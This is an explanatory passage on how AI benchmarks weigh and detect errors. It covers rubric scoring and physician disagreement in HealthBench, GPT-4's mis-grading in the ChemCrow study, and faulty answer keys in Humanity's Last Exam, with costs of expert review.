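| Asks what medicines he takes | +3 | Yes | No |
| Tells him to rest | +3 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **18/28 = 0.64** | **13/28 = 0.46** |

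The answer that could kill the patient gets the higher score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical test, calls this kind of scoring compensatory because strengths in one area make up for failures in another. The physician could prevent this result by adding a criterion that deducts 10 points for advising the family to wait, which would lower Answer A's score to 8/28, or 0.29. But the physician has to anticipate that mistake when writing the rubric.

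The scale also limits how much a grave error can count. A 10-point criterion counts ten times as much as a 1-point one, while a severe error in NOHARM counts 24 times as much as a mild one. The ambulance criterion also loses weight as a physician lists more small merits, because its 10 points become a smaller share of the total.

Averaging over conversations further reduces the weight of emergencies. Only 482 of the 5,000 conversations concern emergency referrals, so a model that scored zero on all of these and 60% on the rest would still average about 54%. Evaluators should report that theme separately. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than the average, and that emergencies were among the unreliable areas.

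### The criteria that several physicians validated

OpenAI also publishes a smaller test, HealthBench Consensus, built from 34 criteria that several physicians agreed were important. They apply to 3,671 of the conversations and cover behaviour such as sending a patient to emergency care or asking for missing information. A third version, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 difficult conversations. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it reported these scores, in per cent:

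| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o on the full test but only 7 points higher on the consensus criteria. The consensus criteria may cover basic behaviour that older models had already learned. Much of the gap on the full test may also come from details that one physician thought worth rewarding and another wouldn't have. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Seven points is still a real improvement, since it cuts the share of missed consensus points from 11.3% to 4.3%.

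### How often physicians disagree

To check the model grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgements came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs, even though colleagues had already validated the criteria.

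Of the seven themes, physicians agreed least on seeking context, where they were unanimous in about 70% of cases, and second least on emergency referrals, at 74%. They agreed most on hedging (how an answer expresses uncertainty), at 81%. About 94% of cases had only two graders, so most disagreements had no majority to settle them.

Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, whereas in the translation study some professionals were much stricter than others. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but this is a weak test because they had to infer each physician's specialty.

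Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe without mentioning their kidneys, one physician may accept sound general advice, while another insists that the chatbot ask about them first. Better-written conversations would prevent some of these disputes, but missing information explains only about 3% of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

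In HealthBench, the verdict on a given answer often depends on which expert is asked, so "experts decide" is only partly true. Random differences between physicians mostly cancel out over thousands of conversations, so a comparison between two models can be sound even when individual verdicts are unreliable, but habits the physicians share don't cancel out. The physicians also judged only whether an answer met a criterion, so their judgements don't show whether a second physician would have given the ambulance criterion 10 points or 6.

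### Testing the model grader

Measured against physicians' judgements, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, because physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4.1 grades about as well as another physician.

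Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object that agreement with physicians is not the same as accuracy. They break down the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians judged whether an answer was factually correct:

| | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians: correct | 3,175 | 221 |
| Physicians split | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both physicians: incorrect | 246 | 205 |

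Even if all three were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4.1 could have been right from 66% to 100% of the time. The bottom row is more worrying because GPT-4.1 passed 246 of the 451 answers (55%) in which both physicians found a factual error. The physicians could be wrong in some of these cases, but a grader that misses more than half the errors two physicians agree on is a poor safeguard, and the overall F1 doesn't show this.

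Outside evaluators often use a different grader. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o-mini, after finding no significant difference between three candidates on OpenAI's grader test. Yet on a sample of 250 consensus conversations, it measured an error rate of 20% for OpenAI's o1, compared with the 8% OpenAI reported. Its rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also about twice what OpenAI reported. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such large gaps. The change of grader is probably the cause, and if so, passing the grader test does not make two graders interchangeable.

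### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI addressed some of these problems in HealthBench Professional, which Soskin Hicks and colleagues published in April 2026. Three or more physicians adjudicated each rubric in three phases, so one physician no longer decides the points alone. The test has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with consultations, documentation or research.

Kaul and Khurshid count 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation. With so few, small merits are less likely to outweigh a grave omission. If the chest-pain rubric had only its first two criteria, Answer A would score 5/15 and Answer B 10/15, which ranks them correctly. OpenAI also adjusts the score for length, since a longer answer has more chances to collect points.

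OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 in its product for clinicians with physicians, who answered questions in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. The physicians scored 43.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. On the original HealthBench, physicians working without AI had scored 13 out of 100. Those who could consult the models of April 2025 scored 48, and the models alone scored 49.

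Physicians do surprisingly badly on criteria that other physicians wrote. Completeness accounts for 39% of the original criteria, which probably lowered the scores of anyone who wrote a short reply. Physicians may also expect more of a chatbot than of themselves. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional to guidelines or similar documents, but large studies estimate that physicians follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some of those departures are mistakes and others are good judgement about an unusual patient, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean bad care.

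The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, reran both tests on newer models. It dropped the original HealthBench from its ranking because the scores of eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to much weaker ones, had a standard deviation of 4 points or less. HealthBench Professional still separates models:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of ten models |
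|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 |

All ten models did better at communicating with patients than at deciding what to do for them, although the communication scores are based on at most 32 conversations. Scores ranged most widely on safety and ethics, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5. The models most often lost points for failing to ask for missing information. Physicians also disagreed most about this on the original test, so some of the apparent weakness may reflect differing views about when a question is worth asking.

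### Whose priorities the points reflect

Kenyan researchers criticised HealthBench in 2025 for relying on expert opinion instead of stronger evidence, neglecting tropical diseases and making Western assumptions about care. They proposed scoring answers against clinical guidelines, including African ones, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they did not run such a test. *GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians set the points without explaining why one element matters more than another. Its alternative is to generate rubrics automatically from guidelines.

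Kaul and Khurshid think guidelines are also too crude a standard, because committees update them slowly and can't foresee every patient. They would rather test models against what happened to real patients after treatment. That would be the best evidence of severity, but it is hard to obtain when nobody followed the chatbot's advice. Their 86% figure also suggests that switching to guidelines would change the Professional rubrics less than the critics might expect, unless the guidelines came from somewhere else.

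OpenAI tried to cover different regions. Global health is the largest theme in the original test, with 1,097 conversations. But *ClinConsensus* finds no coverage of China's own guidelines. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) examined how well HealthBench suits Japan, using machine-translated conversations and a model grader. No Japanese medical experts checked the results, so the study is weak evidence about Japanese practice.

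Patients' priorities count only as far as physicians anticipate them. The woman who was afraid of needles might have given that criterion 10 points, because advice about doses won't help her if she never injects the insulin.

OpenAI also builds the test on which it scores its own models. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians whose feedback is used both to write evaluation criteria and to improve the models. A model shaped by these physicians' preferences will probably do well on rubrics that reflect those preferences. A separate panel preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to physicians' answers, but OpenAI ran that comparison too.

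In September 2026 OpenAI corrected its published HealthBench figures for GPT-6 Astra after finding a misconfiguration. *InclusionMed*'s results are more independent, although they still depend on OpenAI's rubrics and on GPT-5.4 as the grader. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the ten models in all six named specialties on HealthBench Professional, but came seventh on PhysicianBench, where models carry out tasks in patients' electronic records. The two tests require different skills, so the difference in rank doesn't prove that OpenAI's rubrics favour its models.

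## ChemCrow: a language-model grader and expert chemists disagree

HealthBench's model grader checks answers against criteria that physicians wrote. A grader without such criteria has to find the errors itself, and an early chemistry experiment suggests that it can do this badly. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) introduced ChemCrow, an assistant that connects GPT-4 to chemistry software, in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. They gave ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 the same tasks, then had expert chemists and another copy of GPT-4 score the answers. The chemists preferred ChemCrow, but the GPT-4 grader preferred plain GPT-4.

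### Fourteen tasks and two kinds of grader

In ChemCrow, GPT-4 writes what information it needs, names a tool and its input, and stops. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and GPT-4 continues from there, repeating the process until it reaches an answer. The version that Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) published in a journal had 18 tools, for jobs such as predicting the product of a reaction or searching the literature. GPT-4 without the tools had to answer from memory.

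The researchers developed the 14 tasks with expert chemists. Each task was to find a way to make a substance, propose a new molecule with certain properties, or explain a reaction. Four chemists scored every answer on three criteria, but the GPT-4 grader's instructions covered only two of them.

| | Four chemists | GPT-4 grader |
|---|---|---|
| Judged whether the chemistry was correct | Yes | No |
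| Judged the quality of the reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Judged whether the answer completed the task | Yes | Yes |
| Preferred system | ChemCrow | Plain GPT-4 |

The grader's prompt gave it the role of a chemistry teacher scoring two students from 1 to 10. Neither the chemists nor the grader had severity tiers, so each chemist decided how far a mistake should lower the score, judging its severity and its weight together.

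To keep the chemists from recognising the systems, the researchers shuffled the order of the answers and rewrote ChemCrow's in a more ordinary style. They also turned the chemical names into drawings. This was hard for GPT-4's answers, because the names often didn't match the reactions described in the text, and an answer could be read in several ways. Whoever prepared the drawings therefore influenced what the chemists saw as GPT-4's mistakes.

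The chemists rated ChemCrow higher than plain GPT-4 on correctness and task completion. They rated the two systems' reasoning about equally, which makes sense because GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. Plain GPT-4 did better on easy tasks, such as planning how to make paracetamol, where it had probably memorised the answer.

In an early version of the preprint, ChemCrow led in the human scoring by nearly 4.4 points out of 10, apparently on chemical correctness, and by 2.75 on task completion, while the GPT-4 grader rated the two systems about equally. The researchers had done the human scoring themselves and recommended that an impartial team of chemists repeat it. Later versions report the panel of four.

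### A convincing plan that didn't work

One task asked for a way to make a known catalyst, a substance that speeds up other reactions. ChemCrow proposed a single step, which the chemists rated highly. GPT-4 proposed a long, detailed plan. The supplement to the journal version, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), lists the faults that the chemists found in GPT-4's plan:

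- It didn't lead to the catalyst.
- It might lose the molecule's handedness, the property that distinguishes it from its mirror image.
- It included unnecessary steps to protect parts of the molecule from reacting.
- Some of its chemical names were wrong, and software couldn't interpret them.
- Its descriptions of the reactions needed interpretation.

The supplement doesn't rank these faults, but they differ a lot in seriousness. Unnecessary steps waste time and material, whereas a plan that ends in the wrong molecule has failed. Losing the handedness could be nearly as bad, because chemists use this catalyst to make one mirror image of a product rather than the other. Someone who didn't know what the catalyst was for might think the lost handedness was a minor error.

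The GPT-4 grader gave this plan the higher grade, writing that it "addresses stereochemistry and protecting group strategies" and "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". Stereochemistry includes handedness, so the grader praised two of the things the chemists had criticised. It apparently recognised the topics a good answer would discuss without checking whether the plan handled them correctly.

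Physical evidence also supports the chemists' view. A laboratory robot at IBM carried out ChemCrow's syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts, including this one, and all four produced the intended substance.

A non-chemist could have caught some of the mistakes in these tasks. In an example from the early version, ChemCrow compared the cost of making a cholesterol drug with the cost of buying it. It concluded that buying was cheaper because the ingredients cost $91 and a single milligram of the drug cost $6. But the main ingredient alone came in a 250-milligram pack, so any careful reader could have noticed that the comparison was unfair.

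### An unnoticed error has no severity

When a grader misses an error, the grade depends on what it can see instead, such as fluent writing and apparent completeness.

Suppose a fluent answer earns 9 points for its presentation but contains an error that should cost 8. A plainer answer earns 7 points and has no errors. If $d$ is the probability that the grader notices the error, the fluent answer's expected score is

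$$9 - 8d.$$

The fluent answer gets 1 point if the grader detects its grave error and 9 if it doesn't. The plainer answer scores higher on average only if $d$ is above 0.25. Raising the penalty from 8 to 20 lowers that threshold to 0.10, so steep weights can help when the grader detects grave errors only some of the time.

Grading more answers would help if the grader missed errors at random, but ChemCrow's grader, GPT-4, had also written the faulty plan. If GPT-4 lacks the information that a reaction fails, it will probably both propose the reaction and approve it. It would then miss the same error in every answer that depends on that reaction.

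The grader did notice some problems. The early version includes a task about the hazards of producing THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. Plain GPT-4 gave only general laboratory safety advice, and the grader gave it 5 out of 10 for not addressing the question. ChemCrow got 9, although it listed "HIV transmission risk" among the drug's hazards. THC doesn't carry the virus, but the grader's comments didn't mention the error. Comparing an answer with the question can reveal a missing section, but not a wrong entry in a list that looks complete.

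A weakness of the experiment is that some of the disagreement comes from the grader's instructions. Bran and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider only the thought process and whether the answer addressed the task, and it might have found more errors if they had asked it to look for them. But applying those two criteria also requires knowledge of chemistry. The catalyst plan looked complete because it ended with the name of the catalyst, and a grader would need to follow the reactions to see that the plan would not produce it.

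Bran and colleagues concluded that a model without the understanding to do a task also lacks what it needs to grade it. They called such graders unusable for comparing models where factual accuracy matters. In the journal version, they wrote that these methods, "for now, cannot replace expert human assessment". They regretted this because relying on chemists limits how much anyone can test.

### Adding tools and reference answers

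Tools could have helped ChemCrow's grader. The researchers used free software to turn chemical names into drawings, and it could not convert some of GPT-4's names. A grader with the same software could have flagged those names without knowing any chemistry. Reaction-prediction software might also have shown that the plan led to the wrong molecule.

The grader would still have to interpret the results correctly. When the researchers ran ChemCrow five times on one task, its tools found the right products every time, but in two runs GPT-4 misidentified one product as a different type of molecule and drew the wrong conclusion.

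Models also know far more chemistry than they did in 2023. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (2025) introduced ChemBench, a test of more than 2,700 questions. On average, the best models outperformed the best chemists in the study. The models still struggled with some basic tasks and were overconfident, and overconfidence is a particular problem in a grader. Some researchers now want to remove people from the process, and *An Automated Evaluation Agent for Q&A Pairs and Reticular Synthesis Conditions* (2025) presents a group of models that labels chemistry questions, answers and synthesis conditions without them.

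A reference answer is the simplest aid, because the grader then only has to compare two texts. NOHARM's graders did about as well as physicians at a similar task, but they had the physicians' own ratings as a rubric. In *MSQA*, Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested grading with a reference answer on 1,757 graduate-level materials science questions. They gave GPT-4o a reference answer and a rubric, and it marked each answer as correct, mostly correct or incorrect. Its verdicts matched human annotators' about 77% of the time.

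The 77% is raw agreement, so some of it comes from chance. GPT-4o marked 25% of the answers from one model, Grok-3, as correct, 60% as mostly correct and 15% as incorrect. If people and the grader both used the labels at those rates, they would agree on about 45% of answers by chance, and 77% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.59. That is far from perfect, but it seems better than the agreement between ChemCrow's grader and the chemists.

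Cheung and colleagues count "mostly correct" as correct, so an error that leaves an answer in that middle category does not lower the score. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.5%, with 1,026 answers marked mostly correct and only 37 marked correct. If only fully correct answers had counted, it would have scored about 2%. Its score therefore depends almost entirely on how GPT-4o separated tolerable errors from unacceptable ones.

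A weaker grader drew that line very differently. Cheung and colleagues also tried GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, as the grader of long answers:

| Model answering the questions | Score from GPT-4o | Score from GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 46.4% | 92.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.3% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 60.5% | 96.1% |

GPT-4o mini rewarded long answers and accepted vague ones. It also passed an answer that called a battery's solid electrolyte an anode material. The anode is one of the battery's electrodes, and the electrolyte carries ions between them. GPT-4o caught the mistake.

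The reference answers also contain errors. Three language models wrote them from published papers, and GPT-4o, which was also the grader, merged the three versions. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 50 and found that about 93% were accurate, relevant and coherent. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 125 of the 1,757 reference answers are faulty, and a grader that relies on them may penalise a correct answer.

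### Models can see an error and still misjudge it

Even a grader that notices an error may rank it differently from people. Sun and colleagues had four language models rate the same image descriptions as the students. In one version of the task, raters saw a correct description beside a faulty one that differed by a single Chinese character, so they were unlikely to overlook the error. The table shows how many more points out of 100 each rater took off for a wrong clothing colour or gender than for a wrong age.

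| Rater | Wrong colour | Wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12.5 | 25.3 |
| Doubao | 4.2 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.0 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o | −1.3 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −4.4 | 13.3 |

All the models treated a wrong gender as worse than a wrong age, but by a smaller margin than the students did. None of them treated a wrong colour as significantly worse than a wrong age. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was furthest from the students on colour.

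GPT-4o's ratings also changed with the format. It scored descriptions with a wrong age about 32 points higher when it compared them with a correct text than when it compared them with the picture, while the students' scores hardly changed. A fixed cut-off for a "severe" error would therefore have flagged many more of the same errors in one format than in the other.

The models differed from the students, but these results don't show that the students were right. No expert can say whether describing a yellow shirt as red is worse than describing a young man as old. A specialist could rank chemistry errors by their consequences, but neither *MSQA* nor the ChemCrow study asked chemists and a model to sort the same errors by seriousness.

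*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence about newer models. It presents a test of 1,180 multiple-choice questions based on published papers. Each question includes a drawing of a molecule or reaction and a description of an effect that chemists observed, and the model must choose which part of the structure best explains the effect. All the options refer to parts that are present, so the model has to decide which one matters most.

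GPT-5.4 made 140 errors on a sample of 600 questions. In 100 of these, it had read the drawing correctly and knew the relevant chemistry but chose the wrong feature as the main cause. These errors largely persisted when the researchers supplied a description of the structure and the relevant chemistry. Choosing the main cause of an effect and choosing the worst of several mistakes both require weighing facts that the model already has, though the tasks are different. If grading severity is similar, giving the grader more references may not be enough.

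Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to grade questions and decide which to keep. Eight chemists rated 600 of the accepted questions on the same four qualities, from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 0.919 between the model and the chemists and 0.913 among the chemists on AC2, a measure that corrects for chance and handles ratings clustered at one end better than kappa does. Nearly all the ratings were high, which made close agreement easier. The chemists also gave lower marks to 60 questions the model had rejected, without knowing its verdict, which is better evidence of agreement. But rating the quality of a question is a different task from finding the flaw in a synthesis plan.

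### One chemist's expertise covers only part of chemistry

The ChemCrow researchers treated expert chemists as the standard for the whole field. *ChemExplain* gives some idea of how far one chemist's knowledge extends. Its eight chemists, five of them faculty members, also answered the 600 sample questions without seeing the source papers. They averaged 73.3%, with individual scores from 68.3% to 80.0%. Guessing would give 25%.

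One of the eight, a faculty member with more than 15 years' experience in organic and medicinal chemistry, marked which questions lay outside his research area. His results differed enormously between the two groups:

| Questions | Chemist | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Within his area (340) | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Outside his area (260) | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All 600 | 71.7% | 76.7% |

He may have been more likely to label a question as outside his area if he found it hard, which would exaggerate the gap. But GPT-5.4 did better on the questions he labeled this way than on the rest, so they probably weren't harder in general.

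Within his area, this chemist would check GPT-5.4's answers much better than another copy of the model would. Outside it, he would often "correct" answers that were already right, even though any study could fairly call him an expert chemist. The NOHARM generalists had a similar problem with specialist advice, but a physician knows which specialty a case belongs to. A computer scientist who recruits "a chemist" to grade answers may not know that polymer questions and drug questions need different chemists.

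ChemCrow's panel had an easier task than the one in this test. Its members could examine a finished answer, and some of GPT-4's faults were obvious enough for chemists in several fields to spot. Their preference for ChemCrow is therefore believable, but they might have been less reliable in judging a subtle error in an unfamiliar area.

Combining answers from chemists in different fields improves accuracy a lot. At least five of the eight chemists chose the answer supported by the source paper on 94.0% of the questions, and that answer received the most votes on 99.7%. When two or three chemists were wrong, they usually chose different wrong answers, so their errors didn't produce a majority for any one of them.

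Having eight chemists grade each answer would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask graders to mark answers outside their field, as this chemist did, and send those to someone else.

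## Humanity's Last Exam: what happens when expert checking is rationed

ChemCrow's chemists judged 14 tasks. A test with thousands of questions needs far more expert time, and its organisers have to decide how much of it to give each question. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, 41% of them in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors. They describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature* in January 2026.

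HLE counts every wrong answer the same, whatever its severity, so its scores depend on the first of the three decisions, whether an answer is wrong. Each question's writer largely made that decision in advance by supplying the answer key.

### Selecting questions that models fail

Most contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Each submitted a question with either a short answer or a set of options, and an explanation of the solution. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

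Several language models, including GPT-4o and o1, tried to answer each question before any reviewer saw it. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if no more than one got it right. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

This filter made the exam hard, but it probably also raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A model that solves a question correctly won't match a wrong key, so a question with a wrong key nearly always passes the filter. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would account for 2,100, or 16%, of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

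### A few minutes per question

The reviewers had graduate degrees in the fields they reviewed. Each question received one to three reviews in a first round, mainly to help its author clarify it and give it a definite answer. Organisers and reviewers then chose the best questions in a second round.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the first paper about the test, reports that the organisers asked reviewers to spend three to five minutes on each question. Reviewers could leave an answer unchecked if checking it would take more than five minutes. They concentrated on whether the question followed the guidelines.

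Reviewing all 13,000 questions once, at five minutes each, takes about 1,080 hours. If solving each question properly took two hours, one pass would take 26,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. A reviewer can notice a vague question in five minutes, but can rarely find a mistake in a graduate-level solution in that time.

The organisers did arrange thorough checks on a sample of questions. Before release, students from leading American universities fully solved 200 questions, and the organisers, question writers and students discussed each apparent error until they agreed. The organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults, then repeated the exercise with another 200. They estimate a final "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public questions, although the solvers were students.

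The 15.4% estimate comes from a sample of 200, so it could easily be off by 5 percentage points in either direction. It implies about 385 disputed answers among the 2,500, most of them outside the sample and therefore unidentified. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors through a bug bounty programme.

### Why 18% can become 25%

FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the biology and chemistry questions in 2025. It combined AI analysis with human review and found that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

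The exam's organisers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and estimated the disagreement rate at about 18%. They used several reviewers per question and believe the question's author should have a chance to reply. When they counted every question to which even one expert objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. If the two sets of questions are comparable, the counting rule explains about 7 of the 11 percentage points between the two audits.

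Both rules have merit. In several disputes, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer, so counting the others' objections as errors would have been a mistake. But an author who defends an answer has a stake in the result, and reviewers may defer to whoever argues most confidently. For an answer key, the stricter rule is probably safer. A test with 2,500 questions can do without some good ones, while a faulty question affects every model's score.

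The organisers also argue that outside reviewers misunderstood some questions. Some answers come from the contributors' own laboratory experience, so a literature search may not confirm them, and some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. This may well explain part of the disagreement. But according to the abstract of the *Nature* paper, each solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". Other evaluators can't tell whether a model got a question wrong if only the person who ran the experiment can confirm the answer.

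### HLE-Verified

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. The team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen language models. They assessed each question, answer and explanation separately, so that a sound question would not be rejected because of a clumsy explanation.

In the first stage, outside experts marked each part as valid or invalid. Language models attempted every question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then decided which questions to keep unchanged. In the second stage, two groups of experts independently proposed repairs that preserved each question's purpose. Models also suggested repairs, and the in-house experts settled on a final version.

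| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Many of the faults were in the explanations, which don't affect a model's score, or in the formatting, so the 73% figure is not the share of answers that were wrong. The second stage also covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a history question that failed the first stage was very likely to be classed as uncertain. When the team found a fault in an answer it revised, the answer was usually simply incorrect, as in 71% of the answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

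One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, a way to make language models write faster. A small "draft" model proposes the next piece of text, $t$, and a larger "target" model checks it. The system accepts the proposal with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right).$$

The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then identical, so their ratio is 1 and the system accepts everything. The original answer key gave less than 1, because a graphics chip may do the two calculations slightly differently. For example, if rounding turned one probability of 0.5000 into 0.4999, the ratio would be 0.9998.

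Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1. That is correct for the algorithm, though an engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware might defend the original. Someone who had never heard of speculative decoding would mark a model's answer of "1" wrong simply because the original key had "less than 1".

The corrections raised every model's score. The table shows percentage accuracy on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer the team changed.

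| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed, original | Changed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

The corrections did not change the order of these models on the full test, but the faulty questions had distorted the gaps between their scores. DeepSeek was 15.5 points behind Gemini before the corrections and 11.8 points behind afterwards. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third of the four to first.

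The faulty questions also made models look overconfident, because confident, correct answers were marked wrong when the answer key was wrong. HLE's calibration error measures the mismatch between a model's stated confidence in its answers and its accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

Because models were used in the checking and repairs, the new answer key may lean somewhat towards the answers that models tend to give. There is no obvious sign that Alibaba favoured its own model, since Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than most other models in the comparison.

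### Correct answers that count as errors

HLE's original grader was the language model o3-mini. Its instructions were to judge only whether the final answer matched the key, and not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This keeps the marking consistent, but when the key is wrong, o3-mini has to mark a correct answer as an error, even if it could have worked out that the key was wrong.

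The problem gets worse as models improve. Let $a$ be the share of questions a model really answers correctly, and $r$ the share with a wrong key. Assume that the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question and never happens to match a wrong key. Its score is then $a(1-r)$, and the share of its recorded errors that are really correct answers is

$$\frac{ar}{1-a(1-r)}.$$

Taking the organisers' 15.4% as the share of wrong keys gives these results:

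| Questions really answered correctly | Score on the exam | Recorded errors that are really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 42% | 13% |
| 75% | 63% | 32% |
| 95% | 80% | 75% |

The faulty answer keys hardly matter for a weak model, but three quarters of a very strong model's "errors" would be correct answers. A panel grading the severity of those errors would spend most of its time reviewing correct answers. Ecologists had found the same kind of fault in ImageNet's animal labels, but a knowledgeable person could often see the problem by looking at the picture.

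An answer that doesn't match the key can also be defensible. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) selected 90 multi-step HLE physics questions but had to drop 11 while labelling the models' answers. Some of the 11 made no physical sense or contradicted themselves, and others had more than one reasonable answer. One used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a part to the number of stress cycles it can bear before it breaks. The solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles. The key assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard.

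In a typical form of the law, stress is proportional to $N^{b}$, where $N$ is the number of cycles and $b$ is a small negative number. If $b$ is −0.1, assuming 1 million cycles instead of 10 million raises the permitted stress by about 26%. An evaluator without engineering training would think the model had overstated the safe load by a quarter, and might reasonably put the error in the top tier for harm. A specialist in metal fatigue would recognise 1 million cycles as another convention and ask which one the question writer intended.

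### What expert judgement costs

Better checking would have cost more money. Prices for expert work vary widely, partly because the tasks do.

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou et al., 2025) reports what FutureHouse paid the people who evaluated ether0, its language model for chemistry. Four specialists, three with doctorates and one doctoral student, answered up to 200 questions each for comparison with the model. They earned $10 per question, up to $8,000 in total. Five specialists also assessed 15 of the model's written chains of reasoning each, again for $10 apiece, or $750 in total. They rated whether the reasoning seemed genuine, whether it led to the answer and whether it explored alternatives, but not how serious its mistakes were.

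| Task | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Biologists check the label on an ImageNet picture | $0.75 per picture |
| Three annotators mark the errors in a translated segment | $1 per segment |
| A physician grades a chatbot's answer | $5 to $10 per answer |
| A chemist answers a question or assesses ether0's reasoning | $10 per item |
| A contributor writes an HLE question | $200 per public question, if the prizes are spread evenly |

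Having three experts rate each of 4,000 items, which is close to the size of NOHARM's list of medical actions, would take 12,000 ratings. At ether0's rate of $10 each, they would cost $120,000.

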